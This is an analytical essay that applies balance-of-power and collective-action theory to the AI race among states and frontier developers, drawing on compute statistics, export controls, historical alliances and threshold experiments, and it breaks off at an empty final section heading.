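# How States and AI Developers Unite, Compete and Divide One Another in a Capability Race

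## The competitors, what they depend on, and the terms used

In an AI capability race, states and companies compete to build more capable AI systems than their rivals, or to build them sooner. When one is ahead, the others can join forces against it, continue separately, bargain for access to what it has, or concentrate on competing with one another. A modest lead may last a long time unless the rivals act together, which may end it quickly. The two questions are therefore whether a leader in AI can keep its rivals apart and how they respond to its lead.

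The race takes place both among states and among AI developers. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a bipolar world dominated by the United States and China. Behind them are the middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match either country in AI. Segal counts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among them.

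Among companies, the competitors are the developers of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in France.

A leading state and its leading developer do not always cooperate. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while, according to Segal, American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party is clearly in charge, although the firms' interests sometimes differ from the state's.

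### Who depends on whom

Of the resources the competitors depend on, chips come from the fewest suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power (often called "compute"), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

The United States restricts what Nvidia may sell to China, and Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, cannot fill the gap. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, its running data collection, that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers make up part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that they supplied between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia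 H100 chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power China had. In November 2026, one shipment, a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips, turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese firm that assembled the rack, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer who had received it legally in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

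Chinese firms can also rent American chips located in other countries. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such remote access would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026. Three-quarters of the data centres involved are in South-East Asia.

The dependence is mutual but unequal. China limits the supply of rare earth minerals to the United States, as Hindustan Times reports in *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*, and the American lead in chips depends on a manufacturer in Taiwan. Middle powers also have some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chip factories use. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, argues that middle powers control none of the things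 they need, which he lists as compute, model weights (the trained parameters of a model) and access to advanced systems. This is broadly right about finished goods but less accurate for earlier stages of the supply chain, such as ASML's machines.

Cloud computing is the scarce resource among developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most of them do not own the chips they train and run their models on. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

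Google has invested in Anthropic, rents it computing power, and sells the Gemini models that compete with Claude. If Anthropic takes a customer from Gemini, Google loses a sale but recovers part of it through Anthropic's rent and its stake in the company. If Google cut Anthropic's supply to help Gemini, it would damage its own cloud business and investment, and Anthropic would still have Amazon as a supplier. It is therefore hard to say whether Google would gain or lose from a coalition against Anthropic.

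Capital comes partly from the cloud companies and partly from abroad. Gulf states offer energy and money to attract developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), which gives middle powers with little AI of their own something to bargain with. Gulf investment also exposes the American AI buildout to events elsewhere. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt this investment but would probably not derail the buildout.

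The leaders also need customers. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so a Chinese developer has far less revenue to put into its next model. Leicht interprets China's habit of publishing near-frontier models as an attempt to undercut the American share of the market. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relations with the developers, foreign partners may come to distrust American technology and adopt it more slowly.

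A country or company without its own frontier model depends on models from other developers. It can pay for access, which the seller may withdraw, or it can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run it without permission. An open-weight model gives it more independence but is less capable. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, revised its Intelligence Index in October, the best open-weight models scored 32 and the leader scored 58. Some developers also depend on a stronger competitor for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. They can do this only while the competitor lets them use its model, and developers sometimes restrict access. OpenAI, for example, has limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s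 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

All of these are subject to legal permission, over which the United States has the most power. In November 2026 it announced that shipments of advanced chips to four South-East Asian countries would need its consent, and that it would then clamp down worldwide on data centres that give Chinese firms remote access to chips they may not buy. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was ready to enforce the American rules but lacked the means. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament. A government can thus need a foreign power's permission to import chips and still rely on a foreign company to find out what it has imported.

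### Who is ahead in late 2026

Of the AI computing power that chipmakers have supplied since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Epoch AI published these shares on 27 October 2026, using customs records and data on domestic production. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that relays the figures, they run to June 2026 and the gap has been widening. The American share of each year's new supply was 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

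In another count, Epoch AI found in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters and China had 15%. When computing power is counted by owner instead of location, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Nobody outside China knows the country's true total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that two independent estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the needs of Chinese models, both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It gives that figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because smuggling and remote access are hard to observe. A Carnegie Endowment comparison suggests that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together contain less computing power than the single site Amazon runs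 for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana.

The leading state is easy to name, but the leading developer is much harder to identify because the lead in models is narrower, changes hands and depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the index in November 2026, at 65, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and then Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of economically valuable work. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), users who vote blind between answers on the Arena website prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, and the best Chinese model there is 22nd. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the October Intelligence Index but came first on one of the index's nine tests.

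### Terms for what leaders and followers do

Scholars of international politics have terms for the ways weaker parties deal with a stronger one, and most of these terms apply to companies as well as states.

*Balancing* means acting to limit a stronger actor, either by allying with others (external balancing) or by building up one's own strength (internal balancing). China balances internally when Huawei designs AI chips to replace those Nvidia is barred from selling to China. Middle powers that pooled their computing power to train a common model would be balancing externally. *Bandwagoning* means aligning with the stronger actor for protection or a share of its gains. Leicht describes a version in which a middle power picks a patron, secures its data centres and enforces the patron's export rules in return for access to the best systems. *Hedging* means keeping ties with two rival powers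 so as not to depend on either. Malaysia, for example, hosts both American cloud companies and six Alibaba Cloud data centres. *Buck-passing* means leaving others to resist a threat. European governments would be buck-passing if they all wanted an independent European model and each waited for another to pay for it.

A leader can also use a *wedge strategy*, a deliberate attempt to prevent, break or weaken a coalition of opponents. For example, it might offer one middle power cheap chips on condition that it leaves a joint project with the others. Such offers work better where the followers already have a *private rivalry*, a quarrel or competition between two of them that is separate from their relations with the leader. India and China, for instance, both trail the United States in AI and have a border dispute that did not arise from the AI race. Offers work less well where there is a *commitment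 problem*, the difficulty of trusting a promise that its maker will later be strong enough to break. A follower that gives up its own model for guaranteed access to the leader's has little to fall back on if the leader later raises the price.

Two further terms describe what is peculiar to AI. A *diffuse threat* is a danger whose source, timing or victims are unclear, so that no single event calls for a response. An example is the chance that some developer will someday lose control of a system it has trained. A *capability lead* is an advantage that comes from better AI systems and the means to build them, rather than from having more allies. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the Intelligence Index because it did better on the tests, and an agreement among Anthropic's competitors would not by itself have changed its score.

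### Stronger than each, or stronger than all

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all opposition combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A competitor that is stronger than any single rival does not have this advantage if its rivals could stop it by acting together.

Suppose that strength is a single number and that strengths add. A leader with 10 faces three rivals with 6, 5 and 3. It beats any one of them, but loses to all three together, who have 14, and to the two strongest, who have 11. The leader therefore has to keep the coalition from holding, and it matters which member it wins over. Detaching the rival with 6 leaves the other two with 8, and detaching the rival with 5 leaves them with 9, so the leader wins in either case. Detaching the rival with 3 does not help, because the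 other two still have 11. A leader with 15 would not need to divide its rivals, because it is stronger than all three together. In symbols, a leader of strength *L* facing rivals of strength *r*₁ to *r*ₙ is stronger than each when *L* > max(*r*ᵢ), and has a decisive advantage only when *L* > Σ*r*ᵢ. Between those two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether the rivals unite.

Measured by computing power alone, the United States is past the higher threshold, with 72% of the world's total. This does not give it a decisive strategic advantage, because that computing power belongs to companies that compete with one another and rely on Taiwan for replacement chips. A rival also does not have to match a leader to resist it, since a state with nuclear weapons can threaten retaliation however few chips it has. This is why Leicht lists "second-strike prevention", the ability to stop such retaliation,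 among the capabilities that would make AI decisive in war.

No developer is near the higher threshold, though the combined capability of a developer's rivals is harder to define because test scores can't be added together. Two models that score 60 do not make one that scores 120. Rivals could combine their chips, data, staff and money, but the result might amount to less than the total of the parts if they worked badly together, or much more if each had lacked something that another could supply.

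The higher threshold also puts a time limit on the contest. Followers who expect the leader to cross it have to unite beforehand, because uniting afterwards will not help them. The leader has to keep them apart only until it crosses the threshold.

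## When weaker rivals join forces against a leader

According to balance-of-power theory, followers will usually unite against a leader before it becomes too strong for their combined strength. *Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, contains the theory's best-known modern version. Waltz assumed that states want to survive and that no higher authority will protect them. If one state becomes much stronger than the rest, it may conquer them, and they cannot rely on its present good intentions. They therefore arm themselves, copy what made it strong, or ally against it. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Waltz as writing that excessive power in one state's hands "elicits the opposition of others".

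Waltz claimed that hegemony, one state's domination of others, has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate" (quoted in Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007, *The Balance of Power in World History*). He therefore called the period of American dominance after the Cold War "unnatural".

The theory predicts that states will respond differently depending on their distance from the rising power and their own strength. Kaufman and colleagues explain that neighbours should balance more than distant states, because they are the most likely victims and can defend themselves at home instead of sending forces abroad. Strong states should balance more than weak ones. The weakest cannot change the outcome, so they hide or bandwagon, and those in between tend to hedge. The responses to the American lead in AI roughly fit this pattern. China, the strongest follower, is building its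 own chips and models, while Malaysia deals with both sides. But China might have done the same even if it were not trying to check the United States, because AI is profitable and has military uses.

The theory fits companies less well. Unlike a state, a developer has an authority above it, since courts enforce its contracts and governments can stop a competitor from abusing its market position. If a developer loses, its investors may lose their money, but its staff can move to the winner, and some of them may be better off there. Developers therefore have less reason than states to resist a leader whatever the sacrifice.

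### Why some leaders provoke more resistance than others

During the Cold War, Western Europe and Japan allied with the United States, the stronger of the two superpowers. If states balanced against power alone, they would have allied with the Soviet Union. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, and he tested the idea on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. He held that the threat a state poses depends on its aggregate power, proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it was closer to Western Europe, had a large army nearby and seemed more aggressive.

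Aggregate power means a state's total resources, such as its population, industry and armed forces. The concept applies fairly easily to AI, where states can be compared by their chips, electricity and researchers, and developers by their computing power, revenue and staff. However, these totals do not show how much a government could direct against another state. Most American chips, for example, belong to private companies.

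Proximity, as Walt uses it, applies poorly to AI. Armies lose strength over long distances, but a model that runs in Virginia is about as useful, or as dangerous, in Jakarta as in Ottawa. In Walt's theory, distance also helps determine who will resist. When a land power expands, its neighbours know that they will be threatened first. An AI leader has no obvious first victim, so each follower can more easily assume that somebody else will act. Geography still matters to states that fear China more than they fear the United States. Japan and India are much closer to China, and on Walt's reasoning they might accept the American lead in AI in exchange for protection. Among developers, the nearest equivalent of proximity is competition for the same customers. A better coding model threatens a company that sells coding tools more than it threatens a company that makes chatbots for banks.

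Walt defined offensive capability as the ability to threaten another state's territory or sovereignty without unacceptable losses. The definition partly applies to AI. A model that can find and exploit software flaws gives its owner a means of attack, which is one reason for OpenAI to limit its most capable security model to approved customers. But the same ability helps to repair software, and outsiders cannot easily tell how good an unreleased model is. Satellites can show tanks near a border, whereas a follower may learn of a new cyber capability only after someone has used it. A leader can also hurt followers without attacking them, by cutting off their chips or access to its models. Walt's category does not really cover this, because it concerns conquest, and most of these followers are at no risk of conquest by the United States.

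Perceived intentions apply well to both states and developers, but followers may find them hard to judge. A leader that depends on foreign customers has reason to behave well, but may stop once it no longer needs them. Even a leader with good intentions could be a threat if it cannot fully control its own systems. Still, proximity and offensive capability are such poor guides here that followers have to rely more on how the leader behaves. If so, export rules or a sudden loss of access could do more to unite them than a higher benchmark score.

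### A shared interest is not enough

Weaker rivals who agree about a threat may still fail to act on it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that groups tend to provide too little of any good that members enjoy whether or not they contributed to it. Safety from a dominant leader is such a good, because if others contain the leader, a state that contributed nothing is just as safe.

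Suppose a leader has power 10 and three rivals have 4 each. A rival loses 1 by joining a coalition. If the coalition is stronger than the leader, every rival gets safety worth 3, including any that stayed out. Two rivals have only 8, so the coalition needs all three. When all three join, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. A rival that leaves avoids the loss of 1, but the other two are then too weak to provide safety, so it gets 0 and is better off staying. But if nobody has joined, nobody wants to be first, because a rival that joins alone loses 1 and gains nothing. "All join" and "nobody joins" are both stable, even though every rival prefers "all join".

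Which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether the rivals trust one another to join. Joining is worthwhile only if 3 times the chance that both others join exceeds the cost of 1, so each rival must believe that this chance is better than one in three. A rival who thinks each of the others has an independent 50% chance of joining will stay out, because the chance that both join is then one in four. A leader could also break this coalition by paying any one member a little over 2 to leave.

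If a fourth rival with power 4 is added, any three are enough, and all four together are much stronger than the leader. When three join, each gets 2 and the one that stays out gets 3, so every rival would prefer to stay out. A coalition of all four is no longer stable, because any member can leave without making it fail. A coalition of exactly three is stable, but the rivals have to agree on who stays out. If two insist on staying out, the coalition fails and the other two lose 1 each.

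If the four cannot agree on which of them will join, each may join with some probability *p*. A rival's decision matters only when exactly two of the other three join, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The rival is indifferent between joining and staying out when 3 × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 1, which happens at about *p* = 0.84 and *p* = 0.45. At 0.84 the coalition forms 88% of the time, and each rival can expect a gain of 1.8. At 0.45 it forms 24% of the time. Even 1.8 is less than the 2 that each rival gained when there were only three and all joined. A potential ally can make the others worse off by giving each a reason not to join. This assumes that strengths stay fixed. If the leader's strength grew past 12 while the four hesitated, all of them would have to join to stop it, and past 16 they could not stop it even together.

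With only two followers, neither can leave the work of opposing the leader to a third. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of systems with three great powers, finds that the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. Its cases are the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander's empire in the third century BCE, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century CE, and the last of China's Northern and Southern Dynasties in the sixth century. Three cases are not many, but the finding is what one would expect from the example. The study also argues that when one of the three suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it, so such alliances may not last once the threat that prompted them has passed.

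Many states trail the United States in AI, and they are very unequal. Olson's theory implies that a member with a large enough stake may provide a common good alone while smaller members contribute nothing. European governments may therefore reason that China will prevent a lasting American monopoly whatever Europe does. They might also benefit from cheap Chinese models without contributing to their development.

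### Passing the buck and being dragged along

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), by Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, examines two opposite mistakes that allies make. One is buck-passing, as in the 1930s, when Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Germany. The other is *chain-ganging*, in which a state ties itself so closely to an ally that it has to follow that ally into a war it would rather avoid. In 1914 the European powers followed one another into war this way after a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

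Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to whether leaders thought attack or defence was easier. If attack seems easier, an ally may fall within weeks, so its partners must rush to help, whereas they can save their strength if defence seems easier and the ally can hold out for years. Most governments thought attack was easier in 1914, but many changed their minds after the trench warfare of the First World War.

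The corresponding belief in AI is about how quickly a lead becomes irreversible. Followers who think they can copy the leader's methods in a year or two have little reason to form a coalition now. Those who expect the lead to become permanent may commit to any partner that might help them keep up, and be drawn into that partner's disputes. For example, if several European governments built their AI policy around Mistral, they would find it hard to stay out of a dispute between France and the United States over Mistral's supply of chips.

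A government may also fail to balance because of politics at home. In *Unanswered Threats* (2004), Randall Schweller uses the term *underbalancing* for cases where a state does too little, or nothing, against a dangerous opponent that it could help to stop and cannot appease. He attributes it to four domestic conditions: elites may disagree about whether there is a threat, elites may be too divided to settle on a response, the government may be too weak to demand sacrifices, or society may be too divided to accept them. His examples include Britain and France before the Second World War.

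These conditions are easy to imagine in a middle power's response to AI. A defence ministry may worry about depending on American models while an economics ministry wants companies to use the best models available. A national data centre would take public money from other uses, and its benefit is uncertain. Kaufman and colleagues point out that reforms that strengthen a state also harm important groups within it, which then resist. Companies have the same difficulty. Google's cloud division, for example, would probably oppose any coalition against Anthropic.

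### When it pays to wait or to join the leader

Robert Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) uses a formal model to study how states choose sides. One state attacks another, and a third can wait, join the defender or join the attacker. Waiting spares it the losses of fighting but may leave it to face the winner alone. Joining the stronger side improves its chance of winning but lets its partner dictate how they share the gains. A weaker partner is less likely to win but easier to bargain with afterwards. Powell finds no general tendency for states to balance against the stronger side. Much depends on whether forces that fight together are stronger than their separate strengths added up.

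A calculation much simpler than Powell's model shows why this matters. State A has strength 5, B has 3 and C has 2. A and B are about to fight, and the winner will take over the loser's strength. Suppose first that strengths add and that a side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. If C joins A, they win with probability 7/10 and C gets 2/7 of the winnings, so it can expect 0.2 of everything at stake. If C joins B, it can expect 5/10 × 2/5, which is also 0.2. If C waits, it later faces a winner with strength 8 and has a 2/10 chance of taking everything, which is again worth 0.2. The three choices are equal before counting losses from fighting, so C should wait.

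The answer changes if combining strength gives a larger advantage, as in the table's last two columns, where each side's chance of winning depends on the square of its strength.

| C's choice | Strengths add | Strengths squared, partner shares in proportion | Strengths squared, partner can fight C over the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Join A, the stronger | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
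| Join B, the weaker | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Waiting is now the worst choice, because C would be helpless against a winner with 8. C does best by joining A if A can be trusted to share in proportion, but if A may turn on C after winning, C does better by joining B, even though they win only half the time. Bandwagoning thus depends on the commitment problem, and a leader that can credibly promise to share will attract followers that would otherwise oppose it.

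Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* adds that states often join the stronger side for a share of what it wins, not only out of fear. This probably describes many middle powers in AI better than fear does. A Gulf state that hosts American data centres gets revenue, chips and some influence with Washington, none of which it would get from a coalition against the United States. It still risks Washington changing the terms later.

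### What the historical record shows

The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tested the theory on Europe, the region it came from. Their *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* (2005) examined alliances among the European great powers from 1495 to 1999. According to their summary of the results in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against leading land powers that were weaker. This supports the theory only for extreme cases.

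*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) compared the European system with the global maritime system over the same five centuries. At sea, greater concentrations of power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader. The great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger alliances. Levy and Thompson therefore don't find it puzzling that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. They think Waltz's theory describes Europe and perhaps some other continental systems, and that scholars were wrong to apply it to the whole world.

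Scholars devised balance-of-power theory to explain European politics, so Europe is a poor place to test whether it holds throughout history. Kaufman and colleagues therefore chose eight cases from outside Europe or from before the modern period, including the Middle East under Assyria (900–600 BCE), the Greek city-states and Persia in the fifth century BCE, India (about 600–232 BCE), China before its unification in 221 BCE, the rise of Rome, the Americas (1400–1800 CE) and East Asia (1300–1900 CE). They write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) reported the same research in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* and concluded that it contradicts any theory in which systems of states generally tend towards balance.

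The editors could have rejected the theory on outcomes alone, but they also looked at whether states had tried to balance and failed, which gave it a better chance. Their explanations for failure include buck-passing, uncertainty about who the real threat was, and rivals' slowness to copy a rising state's reforms. Some states also became better at governing what they had conquered, so each conquest made the next one easier. Balance sometimes survived because expansion brought the leader into contact with new opponents, as when Russia and the United States entered European politics.

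Greek coalitions against a leading state sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a historian's blog, recounts that between 431 and 338 BCE Greek states joined forces against Athens, then Sparta, then Thebes, and finally failed against Macedon. Rome defeated at least two large coalitions on its way to dominating the Mediterranean, the first of them in the Third Samnite War. Coalitions can form and still lose, so a test that counts only alliances cannot show whether they succeed.

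*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviews four books on the balance of power and finds that they give strong grounds for rejecting the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. It separates three questions that the phrase combines: whether states try to balance, whether power ends up evenly spread, and whether the first causes the second. Power can be evenly spread by accident, and states can try hard to balance and fail. The evidence against Waltz is strongest on the claim that balancing reliably prevents hegemony and much weaker on the claim that states try to balance.

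### What counts as balancing

Much of the dispute is about what to count as balancing. Formal alliances are easy to find in old records, but a state can resist a leader without signing one. Parent and Rosato (2015) argue in *Balancing in Neorealism* that over the past two centuries great powers have typically avoided alliances and have consistently balanced by arming and by copying their rivals' military advances. This can be consistent with Levy and Thompson, because states rarely came close to dominating Europe, and great powers could have allied against those that did while relying on their own forces at most other times. But a list of alliances leaves out much, perhaps most, of what states do to balance against rivals.

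T.V. Paul makes a broader objection. In the mid-2000s he proposed that states had been balancing against the United States by means other than military alliances, using diplomacy and international institutions to obstruct its policies. He developed this idea of "soft balancing" in *Restraining Great Powers* (2018). Critics quoted by Kaufman and colleagues reply that soft balancing is "identical to traditional diplomatic friction". If every disagreement with a leader counts as balancing, no evidence could show that balancing is absent.

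Whether an alliance counts as balancing also depends on its purpose. Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a state that might dominate the whole system. On this definition, a state that allies with the potential hegemon against a neighbour is bandwagoning. Walt would call the same alliance balancing if the neighbour was the greater threat. India's cooperation with the United States against China would therefore support opposite conclusions in the two theories. Some states may also have allied with Britain when it was the leading sea power mainly because they feared France or Germany. Such alliances show that these states were willing to tolerate British naval power, but not that it attracted them.

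The result also depends on where historians draw a system's boundaries. Kaufman and colleagues treat a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it, and they note that even the Roman Empire had a powerful neighbour in Parthia. If the system includes more of Parthia's world, the same period looks more balanced. No count of alliances can include the leaders that held back because they expected a coalition, although these cases would support the theory.

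The same problems arise in AI. A search would find few treaties against the American lead but many national chip programmes and models. A French government that funds a French model could be balancing against the United States or simply supporting French industry, depending on its reasons, and it may well be doing both.

### An AI leader as a land power or a sea power

Levy and Thompson explain the contrast between land and sea powers by noting that sea powers have been more interested in access to markets than in taking territory from other great powers. Their strength was also less threatening. The British navy could blockade a continental state and seize its colonies, but Britain's army was usually too small to occupy the state itself. Other states could therefore trade with Britain, borrow from it and accept its help against their neighbours without much fear for their survival.

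The United States resembles a leading sea power when it sells chips and access to models. Most of its followers want more of what it sells, and it does not need their territory to extend its lead. If the history of sea powers is the better guide, a larger American lead may bring more partners to the American side, whereas Waltz predicted that weaker states would unite against the leader. The leading developer doesn't threaten anyone's territory either, but its followers are more divided. Its customers gain when its models improve, while its competitors lose sales, so customers are likely to bandwagon with it and competitors to balance against it.

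The comparison with sea powers depends on what an AI lead can do. A dominant navy could not disarm a large continental state. If an AI lead let the leader disable an opponent's nuclear weapons or take control of its computer networks, that opponent would have as much to fear as the neighbours of a great land power. China and Russia rely on nuclear deterrence, so they have more reason than Malaysia to see the American lead this way. Followers may therefore disagree about which kind of leader they face, and so about whether they need a coalition.

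A sea power could also lose the benefit of its position by interfering with other countries' trade. During the American War of Independence, Britain stopped and searched neutral ships to keep supplies from its enemies. In 1780 Russia, Denmark and Sweden responded by forming the League of Armed Neutrality, which committed them to protecting their merchant ships by force. By the end of that year Britain was at war with France, Spain and the Dutch Republic. Britain had not threatened the League members' territory, but it had disrupted their trade to fight a war they had not joined, much as American chip controls now impose costs on South-East Asian countries as part of a contest with China.

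## How groups respond to a threat that is hard to locate

The members of the League of Armed Neutrality knew whose navy was stopping their ships and who was losing the cargo. A government worried about AI may not know who is dangerous, when the danger will become irreversible, or whom it will hurt, and any one of these doubts can weaken the case for a joint response.

### Who is dangerous, when, and to whom

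The danger might come from the leading state, a company, a nearer rival that uses AI well, or the technology if its developers lose control of it. These dangers call for different responses. A government that fears the United States will want to reduce the American lead, while one that fears China may want to extend it. A government that fears loss of control will want every developer to slow down, so it needs the leader's cooperation. If Japan, France and Canada each had a different one of these fears, a policy that reassured one could alarm another.

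Doubt within a single government has a similar effect. In the earlier example of three rivals facing a leader, each rival gave up 1 to join the coalition and gained safety worth 3, assuming the leader was the real danger. If the leader is the real danger only with probability *q*, membership is worth 3*q*, even to a rival that is sure the others will join. Suppose a rival is certain that exactly one of the four possible sources is dangerous and thinks each equally likely. A coalition against any one of them is worth 0.75 to it, less than the 1 it would give up, so it joins none. A measure that protected it against two of the four would be worth 1.5, so it would give up 1 for that. Better defences for computer networks might be such a measure, but they would not stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

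Uncertainty about timing makes delay seem less risky. If followers knew that a lead would become permanent at the end of next year, they would know how long they had to unite. If it is equally likely to become permanent in any of the next ten years, a one-year delay adds only about ten percentage points to the risk of uniting too late. A government facing an election may accept that risk, and the next government may do the same.

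States can still cooperate against a threat when they don't know which of them it will hit. If a danger will ruin one of ten states and each is equally likely to be the victim, all ten have reason to pay for protection, much as homeowners insure against fire. They are less likely to cooperate when each thinks the victim will probably be another state. A state with little online infrastructure may expect AI-enabled cyberattacks to hit richer countries, and those countries may expect their own defences to hold.

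### Experiments with a hidden threshold

The economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how uncertainty about the point of no return affects cooperation. They did not tell the players that the game represented climate change. The 400 players, students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, played in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool and another €20 that they could not spend on chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip in the pool paid €0.05 to every player in the group, whoever had bought it. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount for themselves, but neither was binding.

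When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave much less than they had pledged. Ten more groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, and all ten avoided the loss.

Groups did much worse when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips and a spinning wheel chose it after the players had contributed. None of these ten groups avoided the loss, and neither did any of another ten that were uncertain about both the threshold and the loss. Sixteen of the twenty groups had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. Yet players who did not know the threshold had pledged slightly more than those who did. Where only the threshold was uncertain, players pledged an average of 15.8 chips, compared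 with 14.7 when it was known. Their groups contributed about 77 chips in total, compared with 151, and 82% of the players in them gave less than they had pledged.

This is because a known threshold can make each player's contribution decisive. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 15 chips each. The tenth player would save €6 by withholding 15 chips, but would give up €0.75 in returns from the pool and lose €15, so it is better to contribute.

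If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, only a pool of 200 is certain to be safe. Once the pool contains 100 chips, each additional chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. The chip also pays €0.05 regardless, so the buyer gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, while the ten players together get €2. All of them would be better off if everyone bought 20 chips, but each does better by leaving the €1 chips to the others.

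More generally, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide and missing it costs *X*, an extra chip within that range is worth *X*/*R* + 0.05 to its buyer. This exceeds the €1 price only when *R* is less than *X*/0.95, which is about 15.8 chips for a loss of €15. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges and ten groups for each. The second column of the table applies the formula.

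| Threshold | What a €1 chip is worth to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None; one group reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

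The figures in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012, so they probably describe the same groups and are not an independent replication. The three middle rows are the new evidence. Cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, and widening it further made little difference to whether groups avoided the loss. Forecasts might therefore have to improve for a long time before they help. In this game, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 would have saved no groups, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 would have saved several.

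Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that where scientists cannot narrow the range of possible thresholds enough, countries need another way to deter free-riding. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. A vague warning may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds that players facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than players with no threshold.

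### How far the experiments apply to AI

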